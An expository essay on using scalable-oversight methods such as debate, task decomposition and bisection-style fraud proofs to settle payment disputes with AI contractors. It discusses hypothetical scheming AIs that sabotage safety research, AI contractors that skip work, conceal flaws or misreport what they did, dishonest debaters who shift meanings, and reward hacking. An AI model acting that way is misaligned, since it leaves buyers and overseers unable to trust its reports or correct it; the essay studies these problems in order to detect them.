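# Debate, Prover-Verifier Games and Task Decomposition as Procedures for Deciding Disputes over AI Contracts

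## Contracts with AI systems and the problem of proof

An AI contract is an agreement under which an AI system does work for payment. The payment may go to the company that runs the system, to a fund that acts on the system's behalf or, under some proposals for changing the law, to the system itself. If the two sides disagree about whether the work matches what they agreed, a judge, an arbitrator or another third party has to decide who gets the money. AI makes that decision harder because buyers can now hand over work that they lack the time or skill to check, and a judge will seldom be better able to check it.

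AI safety researchers have worked on a similar problem in the field of *scalable oversight*, which studies how a weaker supervisor, such as a person, can judge the work of a more capable AI system. Three of its methods resemble court procedure. In *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge picks one. In a *prover-verifier game*, a strong system must convince a weaker checker that its answer is right. *Task decomposition* splits a large question into smaller ones until a judge can decide each of them directly. Researchers developed these methods mainly to train and supervise AI systems, so using them to decide contract disputes needs its own justification.

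### Why anyone would contract with an AI system

Paying an AI system itself, rather than the company that provides it, needs explanation. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, a journalist's survey of the idea, points out that a chatbot drafts emails on command and gets nothing for it. The case for payment concerns *misaligned* systems, whose goals differ from those of the people who built or use them. Such systems might do certain things only if they gained by it.

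In the Virginia Law Review article *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose that future AI systems that match or exceed people at most paid work should be able to make contracts, hold property and sue for wrongs done to them, as corporations already can. Under present law, such a system would be its developer's property, and the developer could switch it off or retrain it at will. Salib and Goldstein model the result as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does best by attacking, regardless of what the other does, though both would be better off if neither attacked. A side that attacks a peaceful opponent scores 5,000, mutual attack gives each side 1,000, and mutual restraint gives each 3,000.

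Trade changes the calculation because it can continue indefinitely. If every honest exchange is worth 3 to each side, after 1,667 exchanges both have earned more than a successful attack would bring. Salib and Goldstein say the numbers are only schematic, but the argument depends on each of those small exchanges being enforceable, and courts are the means of enforcing them.

In a single sale without a court, a seller who takes the money and delivers nothing scores 5, compared with 3 for an honest exchange. A buyer who takes delivery and refuses to pay also scores 5. Both sides foresee this, so no sale takes place and each scores 1. If there is a court, the injured side sues, and the court makes the cheat pay damages (usually the agreed price) and some of the costs of the lawsuit. This lowers the cheat's score from 5 to 2, so both sides now do better by trading honestly.

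That fall from 5 to 2 depends on the court being able to tell a real delivery from a sham. It usually can for goods on a pallet, but it may not be able to for a security review of a large body of software. If the court caught cheating only half the time, cheating would still score 3.5 on average, which is better than honesty. A larger payment can offset some of this, at a cost that depends on how often the court errs.

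Salib and Goldstein spend little time on the problem of proof. They regard ordinary bargains between people and AI systems as "readily enforceable" through the usual legal process, unlike a pact not to fight, which no court could enforce because a serious breach might destroy the courts. They add that AI systems would need a right to due process in contract cases. They also suggest duties that could go with the new rights, such as keeping logs of the tasks for which a system used its computing power. The logs are meant to help regulators notice a dangerous growth in power, but they would also be useful evidence in a contract dispute. Salib and Goldstein leave the question of how courts should adapt to non-human participants to later work. The main objection to their proposal, which they call a serious concern, is that AI systems able to earn and own property could gather enough resources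 to overpower humanity.

### Paying through a foundation or through trusted people

Under current law, an AI system is not a legal person and cannot enforce a contract. In June 2025, Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris proposed a way around this in *Making deals with early schemers*, published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. A *schemer* is a misaligned system that works strategically against its developers while appearing to cooperate. An *early* schemer is too weak to have more than about a 1 per cent chance of ending up with significant control of the future. It can expect to be replaced by more capable successors that may not share its goals, so a modest payment could serve those goals better than continued sabotage.

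In the central deal, the developer donates money to a foundation, earmarked for the interests of one particular system. In return, the system demonstrates how it is misaligned, stops sabotaging safety research, reports the security holes it knows of and makes no attempt to take over the company. The developer trains the system on documents about the deal so that the agreement applies in all its conversations, including those outside the one that produced it. As the developer confirms that the system has met parts of its obligations, the system may direct parts of the money to any harmless use. Stastny and his co-authors expect a third party to hold most of the money in escrow until better tools make it possible to judge the system's conduct from stored records.

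The foundation's trustees would contract on the system's behalf, so the system has to rely on them more than on the developer. Redwood Research concedes that binding the trustees to this duty might be hard, since the legal system was not designed for it, and recommends choosing them carefully.

*Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs*, a post that traces its core scheme to a discussion with the law professor Gabriel Weil, goes further in the same direction. The developer signs ordinary contracts with several people whom the AI system has named as trustworthy, and each of them publicly recommends that the system work for the developer. The developer owes each of them the compensation if the system complied and would spend the money acceptably. Each also makes the system a promise, which is not legally binding, to spend the money as it asks. If the developer refuses to pay, these people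 can sue, and an ordinary court could then have to decide, under present law, whether an AI system did what it agreed to do. Legal personhood for AI would not make that question easier, and the post lists verifying compliance first among its open problems.

There is some evidence that offers of this kind change what AI systems do. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic gave the model Claude 3 Opus a chance to object to tasks, in some cases with a donation of up to 4,000 dollars to causes of its choice. According to Transformer, the model took the deal more than 75 per cent of the time, and the researchers donated the 4,000 dollars. But the money had no more effect than an offer to bring the model's objections to Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare. The experiment is therefore better evidence for offers in general than for payment. It does not address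 whether an AI system "wants" anything, but that may not matter much. Alexa Pan, who studies such deals at Redwood Research, told Transformer that the systems need only act as though they could make deals.

An AI system cannot credibly promise what people cannot check. This problem bears more directly on a contract for work than whether people would keep their promises to the AI, which is the concern of most writing on these deals. The system may intend to perform, but the buyer cannot tell its promise from the same promise made by a system that intends to cheat. A buyer who thinks that one job in five is worthless, and cannot tell which, should offer at most four fifths of what an honest job is worth, so the honest contractor is paid less because of the dishonest one. Redwood Research acknowledges this barrier, but replies that people can check much of what they want from a scheming AI,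 and that the deal can postpone checking the rest. For instance, if a system confesses to tampering with its own safety tests, researchers can inspect the code that comes with the confession, but they have nothing comparable to inspect when a system promises not to harm anyone in future.

Both the rights proposal and the foundation proposal concern future disputes. Salib and Goldstein describe contracts between people and AI systems as unenforceable at best under today's law, and Redwood Research defers most of its adjudication to a later, more settled time. Neither argument relies on a case that a court or tribunal has decided by debate, a prover-verifier game or task decomposition.

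### A disputed review of 1,024 modules

Suppose a firm orders a review of its software for 100,000 dollars. A *contractor AI*, the system that does the paid work, agrees to examine each of 1,024 modules for one class of flaw, report every flaw, and repair those it finds. It delivers the repaired software with a report stating that it examined all 1,024 modules. The buyer suspects that it skipped some modules, or that it found a flaw and did not report it. The contractor AI's work has left a *record*: logs, drafts, calls to software tools, and messages.

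The price comes to just under 98 dollars a module. If a human expert needed an hour for each module and charged 150 dollars an hour, checking them all would cost 153,600 dollars, more than the job. The buyer could afford to check a few modules, but repeating the whole review would defeat the purpose of ordering it.

The buyer may be disputing any of three things, and they call for different evidence.

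One question is whether the result is right. It is wrong if any module still contains a flaw of the agreed class. A buyer who has found such a flaw can show it to a judge, and an expert can demonstrate it. Showing that no such flaw remains is far harder, because the claim covers all 1,024 modules.

Another question is whether the contractor AI followed the agreed method. If it skipped 40 modules and all 40 happen to be clean, the software is exactly as good as if it had read them, but the buyer has paid about 3,900 dollars for examinations that never took place. Inspecting the finished software cannot reveal this, so proving it requires the record of how the work was done.

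The buyer may also allege concealment, claiming that the contractor AI noticed a flaw in a module and left it out of the report. Proof that the flaw exists and that the AI opened the module would not settle this claim, because an honest oversight and a deliberate omission can leave the same software and the same list of opened files. If many copies of the system worked in parallel, one may have noticed the flaw while another wrote the report, so the judge would also need a rule about whose knowledge counts. Transformer raises a similar doubt about whether a deal with one instance of a model binds the others.

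*Honest performance* means work done by the agreed method and with real effort, with nothing relevant concealed. It does not guarantee a correct result, because a careful reviewer can miss something. A careless reviewer can also reach a correct result by luck. A flaw that remains after the review is a breach by itself only if the contract required flawless software rather than just a proper examination.

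### What a party can observe and what a court can verify

Economists who study contracts call a fact *observable* if a party to the contract can see it, and *verifiable* if whoever enforces the contract can establish it at reasonable cost. Suppose the buyer's engineer watches the contractor AI skip several modules without opening them. The skipping is observable, but it may well not be verifiable if no log survives and the judge has only the engineer's word against the AI's report. A contract term that forbids skipping is then of little use.

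Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, applied this theory to AI. They start from the *complete contingent contract*, an enforceable agreement that fixes the agent's reward for every action in every state of the world. Such a contract would align the agent's interests perfectly with the principal's, but real parties almost never manage to write one. Even "deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday and I'll pay you 200 dollars" omits what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that the reward functions designers use to tell an AI system what to pursue are incomplete for similar reasons. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) reaches the same conclusion about language models, which have too many possible outputs for anyone to assign each one the right reward in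 advance.

Unverifiable facts are a standard reason that contracts are incomplete. People who draft contracts leave out terms that would need expensive evidence or that courts would often get wrong, and tie payment to something easier to count. The firm in the example could pay for each flaw repaired, but that would reward a contractor AI for padding the count with trivial repairs and pay nothing for carefully reading a module that has no flaws. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield recall a similar problem in a boat-racing video game, where OpenAI rewarded a system for points and it circled the targets that gave points without ever finishing the race. Transformer also describes this kind of risk in deals with schemers, where an offer of 5,000 dollars for each piece of evidence of past scheming could make it profitable to scheme and keep the evidence.

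In the textbook case, the parties to a contract typically know what happened and the court does not. The buyer of the software review probably does not know either, since nobody watches an AI system read 1,024 modules. But an AI contractor can leave a far fuller record of its work than a human contractor can, so a court might be able to verify things the buyer never observed. This requires someone to find the few decisive entries in a very large record and explain them to a judge who could not have found them alone. Debate, prover-verifier games and task decomposition are possible ways to do this.

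### Court terms and research terms

The *burden of proof* determines which side loses if the judge is undecided. The *standard of proof* is how probable a claim must be before the judge accepts it; in ordinary civil cases in England and the United States, more likely than not is enough. Suppose the judge thinks it 45 per cent likely that the contractor AI skipped modules, and the contract sets the standard at 75 per cent. If the buyer must prove the skipping, the buyer fails and the contractor AI earns its 100,000 dollars. If the contractor AI must prove that it examined every module, it fails because that claim is only 55 per cent likely, and it earns nothing. Whichever side bears the burden, the judge will sometimes make a *false finding of breach* (a ruling against a contractor AI that performed honestly) or a *missed breach* (a ruling for one that did not).

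*Cross-examination* is one side's questioning of a witness the other side called. It belongs to *adversarial* procedure, in which the parties collect the evidence and argue, and the judge decides between them. In *inquisitorial* procedure, the judge leads the inquiry, questions the witnesses and often appoints the experts. Most of these terms have a rough counterpart in scalable oversight research.

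| In court | In the research | In the software dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Judge or arbitrator | Judge, or verifier in a prover-verifier game | Whoever rules on the 100,000 dollars |
| Counsel for one side | Advocate (research papers say "debater") | An AI system that argues "it skipped module 617", or the opposite |
| Party with the burden of proof | Prover | The contractor AI, if it must show that it examined every module |
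| Adversarial hearing | Debate | Two advocates argue and the judge picks an answer |
| Cross-examination | An advocate's questions to its opponent | "Which log entry shows that the module was open?" |
| Inquisitorial questioning | Consultancy | The judge questions a single AI system |

The match is loose in places. Counsel represents a client, whereas researchers assign an advocate its side, and the advocate need not be the contractor AI or have any stake in the payment. The verifier is often a smaller AI model rather than a person. *Consultancy*, which researchers use mainly as a comparison for debate, fits its row least well because the single AI system is told which answer to defend, while a court-appointed expert is supposed to be neutral.

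## Breaking a dispute into questions a judge can decide

Task decomposition divides the main question into smaller ones, and divides those in turn, until a person can answer each one from a short piece of the record. For example, a judge who could never repeat a review of 1,024 modules may still be able to tell whether the contractor AI opened module 617. These questions form a tree, with the original question at the top and the questions that need no further division, called *leaves*, at the ends of the branches.

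Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, turned this idea into a training method called *iterated amplification*. The method is meant for tasks such as choosing between two designs for a transit system, where human judgment may be poor and the results take ten years to arrive. A human expert receives the question and writes a sub-question, such as which design costs more, and a copy of the AI system in training answers it. After several such exchanges, the expert answers the main question, and the system learns to give that answer directly. At first the system's sub-answers are random, so the expert is in effect working alone. Once the system has learned to answer the questions that the expert can answer unaided, it can help with slightly harder ones, and the process repeats.

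The experiments were much simpler than transit planning. Christiano and colleagues used five puzzles, and a hand-written program divided the questions instead of a person. In one puzzle, the system was given a rule that sends each of 64 numbers to another number, and had to work out where a given number ends up after many applications. The program split a question about 32 applications into two about 16, then into questions about 8, and so on down to a single application, which it could look up. The system learned all five puzzles almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the dividing program per puzzle, whereas training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples. Christiano and colleagues say these results provide no evidence about whether people can divide interesting real-world tasks.

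Training also discards the tree. The finished system answers at once, possibly by quite different reasoning, but a judge would have to keep the tree because the losing side will want reasons. For the software review, the top question might be whether the contractor AI examined all 1,024 modules. Each module then raises three smaller questions: whether the AI opened the file, read it to the end, and ran the check that the contract required. At one minute each, the 3,072 leaves would take an expert about 51 hours and cost 7,680 dollars at 150 dollars an hour. Repeating the review would cost 153,600 dollars, but checking every leaf is still a lot of work if the parties disagree about only one module.

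### Searching for the first difference

In the most extreme form of task decomposition, the judge decides a single leaf. *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) considers a client with a weak computer who pays several servers to run the same long program. If the servers report different results, the client cannot rerun the program to check which is right. The paper's procedure, *refereed delegation of computation*, gives the client the correct result as long as one server is honest, even if the client doesn't know which one. *Refereed Learning* (2025) traces the underlying model, in which a weak verifier faces competing provers, one of them honest, to work by Feige and colleagues in the 1980s and 1990s.

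Each server first *commits* to its record by sending a hash, a short string computed from the data. If the server later alters the record, it will no longer match the hash. *VerSum* (van den Hooff, Kaashoek and Zeldovich) describes the search that follows. The client asks both servers for the state of the computation halfway through. If the two states match, the client asks again at three quarters of the way; if they differ, it asks at one quarter. It keeps halving the range until it finds a single step where the servers agree on the state before it but not on the state after it. The client then checks that step, which at least one server must have got wrong.

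Suppose the software contract fixes the order of the modules and, after each module, requires a fingerprint of all the work so far. The buyer has a second AI system repeat the review in the same order, and its final fingerprint differs from the contractor AI's. If the records first differ at module 617, the search runs as follows.

| Round | Compare records after module | Match? | First difference lies in modules |
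|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | Yes | 513–1,024 |
| 2 | 768 | No | 513–768 |
| 3 | 640 | No | 513–640 |
| 4 | 576 | Yes | 577–640 |
| 5 | 608 | Yes | 609–640 |
| 6 | 624 | No | 609–624 |
| 7 | 616 | Yes | 617–624 |
| 8 | 620 | No | 617–620 |
| 9 | 618 | No | 617–618 |
| 10 | 617 | No | 617 |

Ten rounds are enough because each round halves the record, and 2 to the power 10 is 1,024. An expert then examines module 617 alone, for 150 dollars. Doubling the size of the job would add one round, and a job of a billion steps would need 30. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts the procedure to AI training, but drops the halving when there are fewer than 100 checkpoints and has all the fingerprints sent at once. The parties can also cut the record into more than two parts at a time. *BitVMX* (2024) gives the formula: dividing the record into *n* parts in each of *l* rounds covers *n*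 to the power *l* steps, so 32 parts and two rounds also cover 1,024 modules.

Even for the last step, the judge needs to see only part of the state of the work. In the version described in *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (2022), the referee receives a log of the memory the disputed step read and wrote, checks it against the agreed fingerprint, and carries out the step itself.

The search identifies the losing side, but a payment dispute may also require deciding how much money is owed. If the contractor AI skipped 40 modules, the search finds only the first. Confirming all 40 at an hour each would cost 6,000 dollars, while the skipped work was worth only about 3,900 dollars at the contract price. The contract would therefore have to say how much one proven skip costs the contractor.

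### What the search assumes

The two records must be comparable step by step, but even records produced by computers may not be. Arun and colleagues found that honest providers running the same AI program on different hardware can get different results. Computers round off decimal numbers, so (a + b) + c and a + (b + c) may differ slightly, and different chips add in different orders. Their software library fixes this by making every machine use the same order. It made training and running a small language model about 60 per cent slower on the hardware they tested.

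The parties must also commit to their records before the dispute starts. Otherwise, a contractor AI could learn which module the buyer suspects and then write a plausible account of having read it. Depositing the records' fingerprints with an escrow agent as the work proceeds would prevent later rewriting, but not false entries made at the time.

Finally, at least one party must know the truth and be willing to report it. If the contractor AI and the second reviewer both skip module 617 and record the same false entry, their fingerprints match and no dispute arises. Arun and colleagues note that if both are dishonest in different ways, the referee will expose one and accept the other's wrong result. Two copies of the same model are an especially poor choice of opponents because they are likely to share the same faults.

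Knowing the truth usually means doing the work a second time, which at least doubles the computation. That is still far less than a cryptographic proof that the program ran correctly, which by the same paper's estimate takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as running the program. A buyer could also commission the second review for only one job in ten, chosen at random after delivery. If the second review cost as much as the first, this would add 10 per cent to the average price.

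Blockchain companies already use the search to settle disputes over money. A *rollup* is a system that processes transactions outside Ethereum, a public ledger, and reports the results to it. *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (Berger, Felten and colleagues, 2025) explains how Ethereum can accept those reports without redoing the work. Whoever reports a result puts a deposit in escrow, and anyone may post a rival claim. The two sides then compete in a *fraud proof*, a series of moves that ends with the loser forfeiting the deposit. The three leading rollups secured more than 30 billion dollars in February 2025.

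Arbitrum's *Overview of BoLD* describes repeatedly halving a dispute to narrow it first to one block of transactions, then to a range of about 8.4 million instructions, and finally to a single instruction. A program on Ethereum executes that instruction to determine who was right. Arbitrum began using the procedure on its main network on 12 February 2025. Optimism's *Fault Dispute Game* also halves the dispute until one instruction remains.

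Arbitrum's procedure gives each side limited time, and a claim stands if the opponent fails to answer in time. An honest party can therefore lose because its answers are blocked. Berger and colleagues model an attacker who bribes the people assembling Ethereum's blocks to leave out the honest party's moves. In their simplest model, the honest party has *T* opportunities to make *N* moves and a budget of *D* to pay for them. To be sure of winning, the attacker needs a budget of at least *D* × (*T* − *N* + 1) / *N*. If the honest party must make ten moves and has 20 opportunities, the attacker needs 1.1 times the honest party's budget. With 1,000 opportunities, it needs about 99 times as much. A short contractual deadline for answering a challenge therefore helps whichever side can afford to block the other's answers.

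### Where ordinary work resists division

Each instruction in a rollup has one correct outcome, but a software review does not. Two careful reviewers will write different notes on the first module, so their fingerprints will differ there and the search will stop at module 1 without finding a fault. The contract could require a standard entry for each module, listing the file opened, the tests run and the flaws found, and the parties could compare only those entries. This works much better for deciding whether the AI opened a file than whether it read the file carefully.

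With an AI contractor, unlike a human one, a judge could have someone rerun module 617 and see whether the same text came out, if the contract fixed the model, its instructions and the random choices it makes while writing, and if the hardware problem were under control. A match would show that the agreed system produced the entry, but not whether the reading was any good.

Some faults can't be detected by examining a single step. Suppose 100 modules each contain a flaw, and the contract requires reading carefully enough to find 90% of them. An honest contractor AI misses about 10, and one that skims and finds only 70% misses about 30. A careful second reviewer will catch most of the flaws either one missed, so in both cases the search will almost certainly end at a module with a missed flaw. A judge who treated that flaw as a breach would rule against the honest contractor as well as the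 one that skimmed. To tell them apart, the judge has to consider how many flaws each missed across the whole job.

Errors also build up across the tree. Christiano and colleagues found that accuracy fell slightly with each added level of division, because a correct answer at one level required several correct answers from the level below. This becomes serious in a large job. If an expert decides correctly 99.9 per cent of the time whether the contractor AI examined a given module, and the mistakes are independent, the chance of getting all 1,024 modules right is only 36 per cent. If one skipped module counts as a breach of the whole contract, the expert will wrongly find an honest contractor AI in breach nearly two times in three. If the contract instead deducts 98 dollars for each skipped module, one wrong answer changes the payment by only 98 dollars.

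Searching by halves avoids most of this accumulation if a machine compares the fingerprints. If a person instead judges whether two written accounts agree so far, and is right 95 per cent of the time, all ten comparisons will be right only about 60 per cent of the time. One wrong judgment can send the search to a module where nothing happened. Debate has a related weakness to obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments containing an error that neither side can locate.

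A true answer to a small question can also mislead. Suppose a judge correctly finds from the log that the contractor AI closed module 617 after two seconds. If module 617 is an exact copy of module 212, which the AI had already read in full, a judge who sees only this question will wrongly conclude that the AI skipped the module. Whoever chooses the questions can therefore strongly influence the result, so the other side needs the right to add its own.

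Concealment may be the hardest allegation to divide into smaller questions. An early log entry notes a flaw in module 212, and a report written hours later omits it. Neither document looks wrong by itself. Christiano and colleagues hoped that an expert could divide a question about a hundred-page document by consulting small parts as needed, without reading it all. But someone has to suspect a connection between two distant entries before asking about it. This is one reason to consider using teams of AI investigators to search the record for sabotage.

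### Letting the experts find the crux

When the work has no fixed steps, the two sides can still look for the source of their disagreement. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a way to do this in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*. Two AI systems, called consultants, answer a question independently, with neither assigned a side. If their answers differ, they begin an exchange. At each turn, each consultant reads the other's argument and identifies the *crux*, the premise, inference or sub-question where the two arguments diverge. It then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. The exchange ends when they agree or after five turns, and a weaker AI judge reads all of it and picks an answer. In the debates used for comparison, the same systems had to defend their first answers to the end.

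The test set had 620 cases from three collections of expert-level exam questions, and in each case exactly one of the two consultants had started with the right answer. On average, the judges were right 62.1 per cent of the time after collaborative resolution and 49.2 per cent after debate. Collaboration did better in 10 of the 12 combinations of judge, consultants and question collection. The gap was largest when the small model Gemma-3-4B judged graduate-level science questions. It was right 74.3 per cent of the time after collaboration and 46.8 per cent after debate.

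Choosing between the two starting answers at random would have been right half the time, so debate did no better than chance here. The stronger consultant's first answer was right in 64.6 per cent of cases, so a judge who knew which consultant was stronger could have done slightly better by ignoring the discussion. Jiang and colleagues also ran a balanced version in which each consultant started out right about half the time. Across its 12 combinations, accuracy averaged 58.8 per cent with collaboration and 42.4 per cent with debate, which suggests that the discussion does help. On the hardest questions, though, judges were right only about 35 per cent of the time with one pair of consultants, because the consultant with the correct answer had too often given it up.

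The judges also had a disagreement to decide in only 12 of the 619 cases for which Jiang and colleagues give a breakdown. The consultants reached agreement in the other 607, and the judge adopted the agreed answer in 605 of those. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how AI systems settle differences among themselves than of how a judge rules on a narrowed question. All the judges were AI systems, and with stronger ones debate came out about three points ahead.

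Courts have long narrowed disputes by having the parties state what they still contest. In English civil cases, the defendant must state which allegations it admits, which it denies and which it requires the claimant to prove. Parties to building disputes often use a *Scott schedule*, a table with a row for each alleged defect, columns for each side's position, and a column for the judge's decision. A court may also try one issue first if deciding it could end the case.

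The experts' joint statement is the closest counterpart to collaborative resolution. Under rule 35.12 of England's Civil Procedure Rules, the court can order the parties' experts to discuss the technical issues and write down where they agree, where they disagree, and why. In the software dispute, the experts might agree that the contractor AI opened all 1,024 files and closed 40 of them within two seconds, and disagree only about whether opening a file for two seconds can count as examining it. That question depends largely on what the contract means by "examine", which a judge is well placed to decide.

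English procedure has safeguards that the experiment lacked. An expert's duty to the court overrides any duty to the party paying the fee. An agreement between experts binds the parties only if the parties accept it, so a buyer whose expert conceded too easily can still contest the point. Jiang and colleagues assume that their consultants follow instructions and reason reliably, and they accept that a dishonest consultant would undermine their procedure as much as it would undermine debate. That assumption is hard to make about a contractor AI with 100,000 dollars at stake, so the consultants in a payment dispute would have to be independent systems that the judge appoints.

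## Debate between opposing AI advocates

Collaborative resolution works only if both AI systems report honestly. Debate drops that assumption and makes the two systems rivals, so each gains by exposing the other's mistakes. A judge who could not have found a mistake alone may still recognise it when an advocate points it out.

### The original game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate as a way to train AI systems. Two AI advocates see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the advocate that gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so neither advocate can gain by helping its opponent.

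In one example, a judge asks where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate follows this single line of argument until neither side expects to change the judge's mind, so the judge does not have to compare beaches, prices and weather. An advocate loses if it abandons its line of argument, for instance by switching to Hawaii.

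Debate rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", because the honest advocate needs only one successful objection to expose a lie. If the claim is true, each advocate does best by telling the truth as convincingly as it can. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as a hypothesis to test for each kind of question and each kind of judge.

The game differs from a lawsuit in two ways. First, its advocates choose their own answers and may choose the same one, so neither has to defend a falsehood. In a payment dispute, the contractor AI's advocate argues for payment regardless of what happened, and on any yes-or-no question one of the two advocates is defending the wrong answer. Second, an advocate in the game wins by refuting any one of its opponent's points, whereas a court can reject one of the buyer's allegations and uphold another.

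Irving and colleagues support their proposal with a theorem from complexity theory, which classifies questions by the computing time or memory they require. They replace the human judge with a program that runs in *polynomial time*, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. With one advocate, the program can decide not only the questions it could answer alone but also those whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, such as sudoku puzzles. With two advocates taking turns, it can decide every question in *PSPACE*, the class of questions that a computer could answer with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. The theorem assumes *optimal play*, meaning that both advocates always make their best possible move.

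Counting prime numbers shows how this works. Suppose Alice states how many primes there are below 2 to the power 40 (about 1.1 trillion) and how many of them lie in the lower half of that range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob picks a half she got wrong. Alice then divides that half in the same way, as in a binary search, but with Bob choosing the half each time. After 40 rounds a single number remains, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

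The theorem is only an analogy for debates with human judges, as the paper states. People do not apply a fixed program, and no real AI system plays optimally.

The experiment in "AI Safety via Debate" used pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was an image-recognition program that saw only six pixels of each picture. When the pixels were random, it identified 59.4 per cent of the digits. When an honest advocate and a lying one took turns revealing pixels, and the liar had to name its false digit at the start, the honest advocate won 88.9 per cent of the time. When the liar could change its claim along the way, the honest advocate won only 74.4 per cent of the time. This is a reason to make both sides in a payment dispute state their positions before the argument begins, as courts do.

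The advocates could choose which pixels to reveal but could not fake them. Irving and colleagues note that debate fails if the evidence advocates reveal can be fabricated. For a contractor AI, the record must therefore be authentic before any debate about it can start.

### Checking one challenged step

The 2018 theorem sets no limit on how much computing the honest advocate needs. In the prime-counting debate, Bob can pick out the half with the wrong count only if he can count the primes in enormous ranges himself. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes a version in which the honest advocate needs only moderately more computing than the task takes, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The paper calls this version *doubly efficient* because it limits the computing needed by both the honest advocate and the judge.

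The main example is an AI system that drafts legal contracts. A misplaced comma can cost millions, so every passage has to be right, but having experts read each long draft in full would be far too expensive. Under the proposed procedure, a human reviewer would see only a small number of sentences, and that number would not grow with the length of the contract.

The simplest version assumes that humans always give the same answer to a given question. One advocate, A, writes out every step of its work. Its opponent, B, either accepts the work or names one step as wrong, and the judge checks only that step.

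In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) worked out the minimum number of bits, or yes-or-no facts, that the judge has to read in a procedure of this kind. They call this number the *Debate Query Complexity* of the question. If the work consists of *s* simple logical steps, each combining two earlier results, the judge needs at most log₂ *s* + 3 bits. The judge reads log₂ *s* bits to find out which step B named, and three more for that step's result and its two inputs. This comes to 13 bits for 1,024 steps and 23 bits for about a million.

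They also proved that, for every question debate can efficiently decide, the number of bits grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. That general result assumes advocates with unlimited computing power, and it is an open question whether debates between real language models need so little reading. Counting bits also understates the work some judgments take. Whether the contractor AI examined module 617 properly is one yes-or-no fact, but an expert may need an hour to establish it.

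Experts may also disagree about that fact. The main version of doubly-efficient debate allows for this by treating each human judgment as a probability.

1. A claims that a stated procedure, carried out with human judgments, would end in "yes" at least two times in three. B disputes this. For a draft contract, the procedure might be to check each clause against the client's instructions and then decide whether the whole draft is acceptable.
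2. At each step, A states the probability of a "yes", given the results so far. It might estimate a 75 per cent chance that a reader would find clause 12 clear.
3. The advocates draw the result at random with that probability. Each gets a random number from a separate copy of the other, and they combine the two numbers so that neither side controls the draw.
4. B may stop at any step and challenge A's estimate.
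5. If B stops, the judge puts that one question to human reviewers many times. A wins if the share answering "yes" is close enough to its estimate, and otherwise loses.
6. If B never stops, the result of the last step decides the debate.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that the advocate with the right answer can win at least 60 per cent of the time, whatever its opponent does. They also checked a version of the proof in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments. The majority result of 101 independent debates would be right about 98 per cent of the time.

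The number of human judgments grows with *K*², where *K* measures how sensitive the final answer is to small changes in the individual judgments. If no judgment's probability changes by more than ε, the probability of the final answer must change by no more than *K* × ε (a *Lipschitz condition*). For work with *T* steps, the procedure saves effort only when *K* is well below the square root of *T*, which is 32 for 1,024 steps.

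*K* depends heavily on how the software contract is worded. If the question is whether the contractor AI examined every module, small chances of error in the 1,024 findings add up, as they did for the expert who checked them all. *K* is then about 1,024 and *K*² about a million, so debate would save nothing. If the question is instead whether the AI examined a module picked at random, changing the probability of each finding by one in a thousand changes the probability of the answer by only one in a thousand, so *K* is 1. This is another reason to prefer a deduction for each skipped module to an all-or-nothing payment.

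Even when *K* is 1, the formula in the published procedure has the judge put the challenged question to reviewers about 20 million times. The version checked in Lean uses different constants. A real procedure would have to accept less precision. With 100 experts, a judge could measure a probability to within about ten percentage points, and would catch only larger errors. The theorem shows that the amount of judging does not rise with the size of the job, but it does not show that this amount is feasible.

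Debate also has two requirements that matter for contracts: a person with enough time must be able to follow the whole written argument, and the human answers must be right on average. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when people are consistently wrong about some questions.

### Questioning an earlier copy

An advocate can avoid a challenge by changing what its words mean. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, encountered this problem when they had people debate physics puzzles at OpenAI in 2019. In one puzzle, an iceberg containing a large air bubble floated in a tub. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice with the air inside it. The claim that displacement increased was true under one meaning, but the conclusion that the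 tub overflowed required the other. Whichever part the honest debater attacked, the dishonest one switched to the meaning that protected it. Pointing out the switch within the 250-character limit did not reliably work.

Their remedy is *cross-examination* of a copy. Whenever an advocate makes a statement, the system saves a copy of that advocate. The opponent can later ask the copy, which has no information about the debate since then, what the statement meant. If it consistently answers that "the iceberg" means the ice alone, the honest advocate attacks the part of the argument that fails under that meaning. If its answers conflict, the honest advocate shows the conflict to the judge. In theory, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a larger class in which the proof of an answer may be exponentially long.

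A trial lawyer does something similar by confronting a witness with an earlier statement that contradicts the testimony. Under Rule 613 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, the witness must normally have a chance to explain or deny the statement before the lawyer introduces separate evidence of it. An amendment of 1 December 2024 made this order the default, and North Dakota's courts have since copied it into their own rule.

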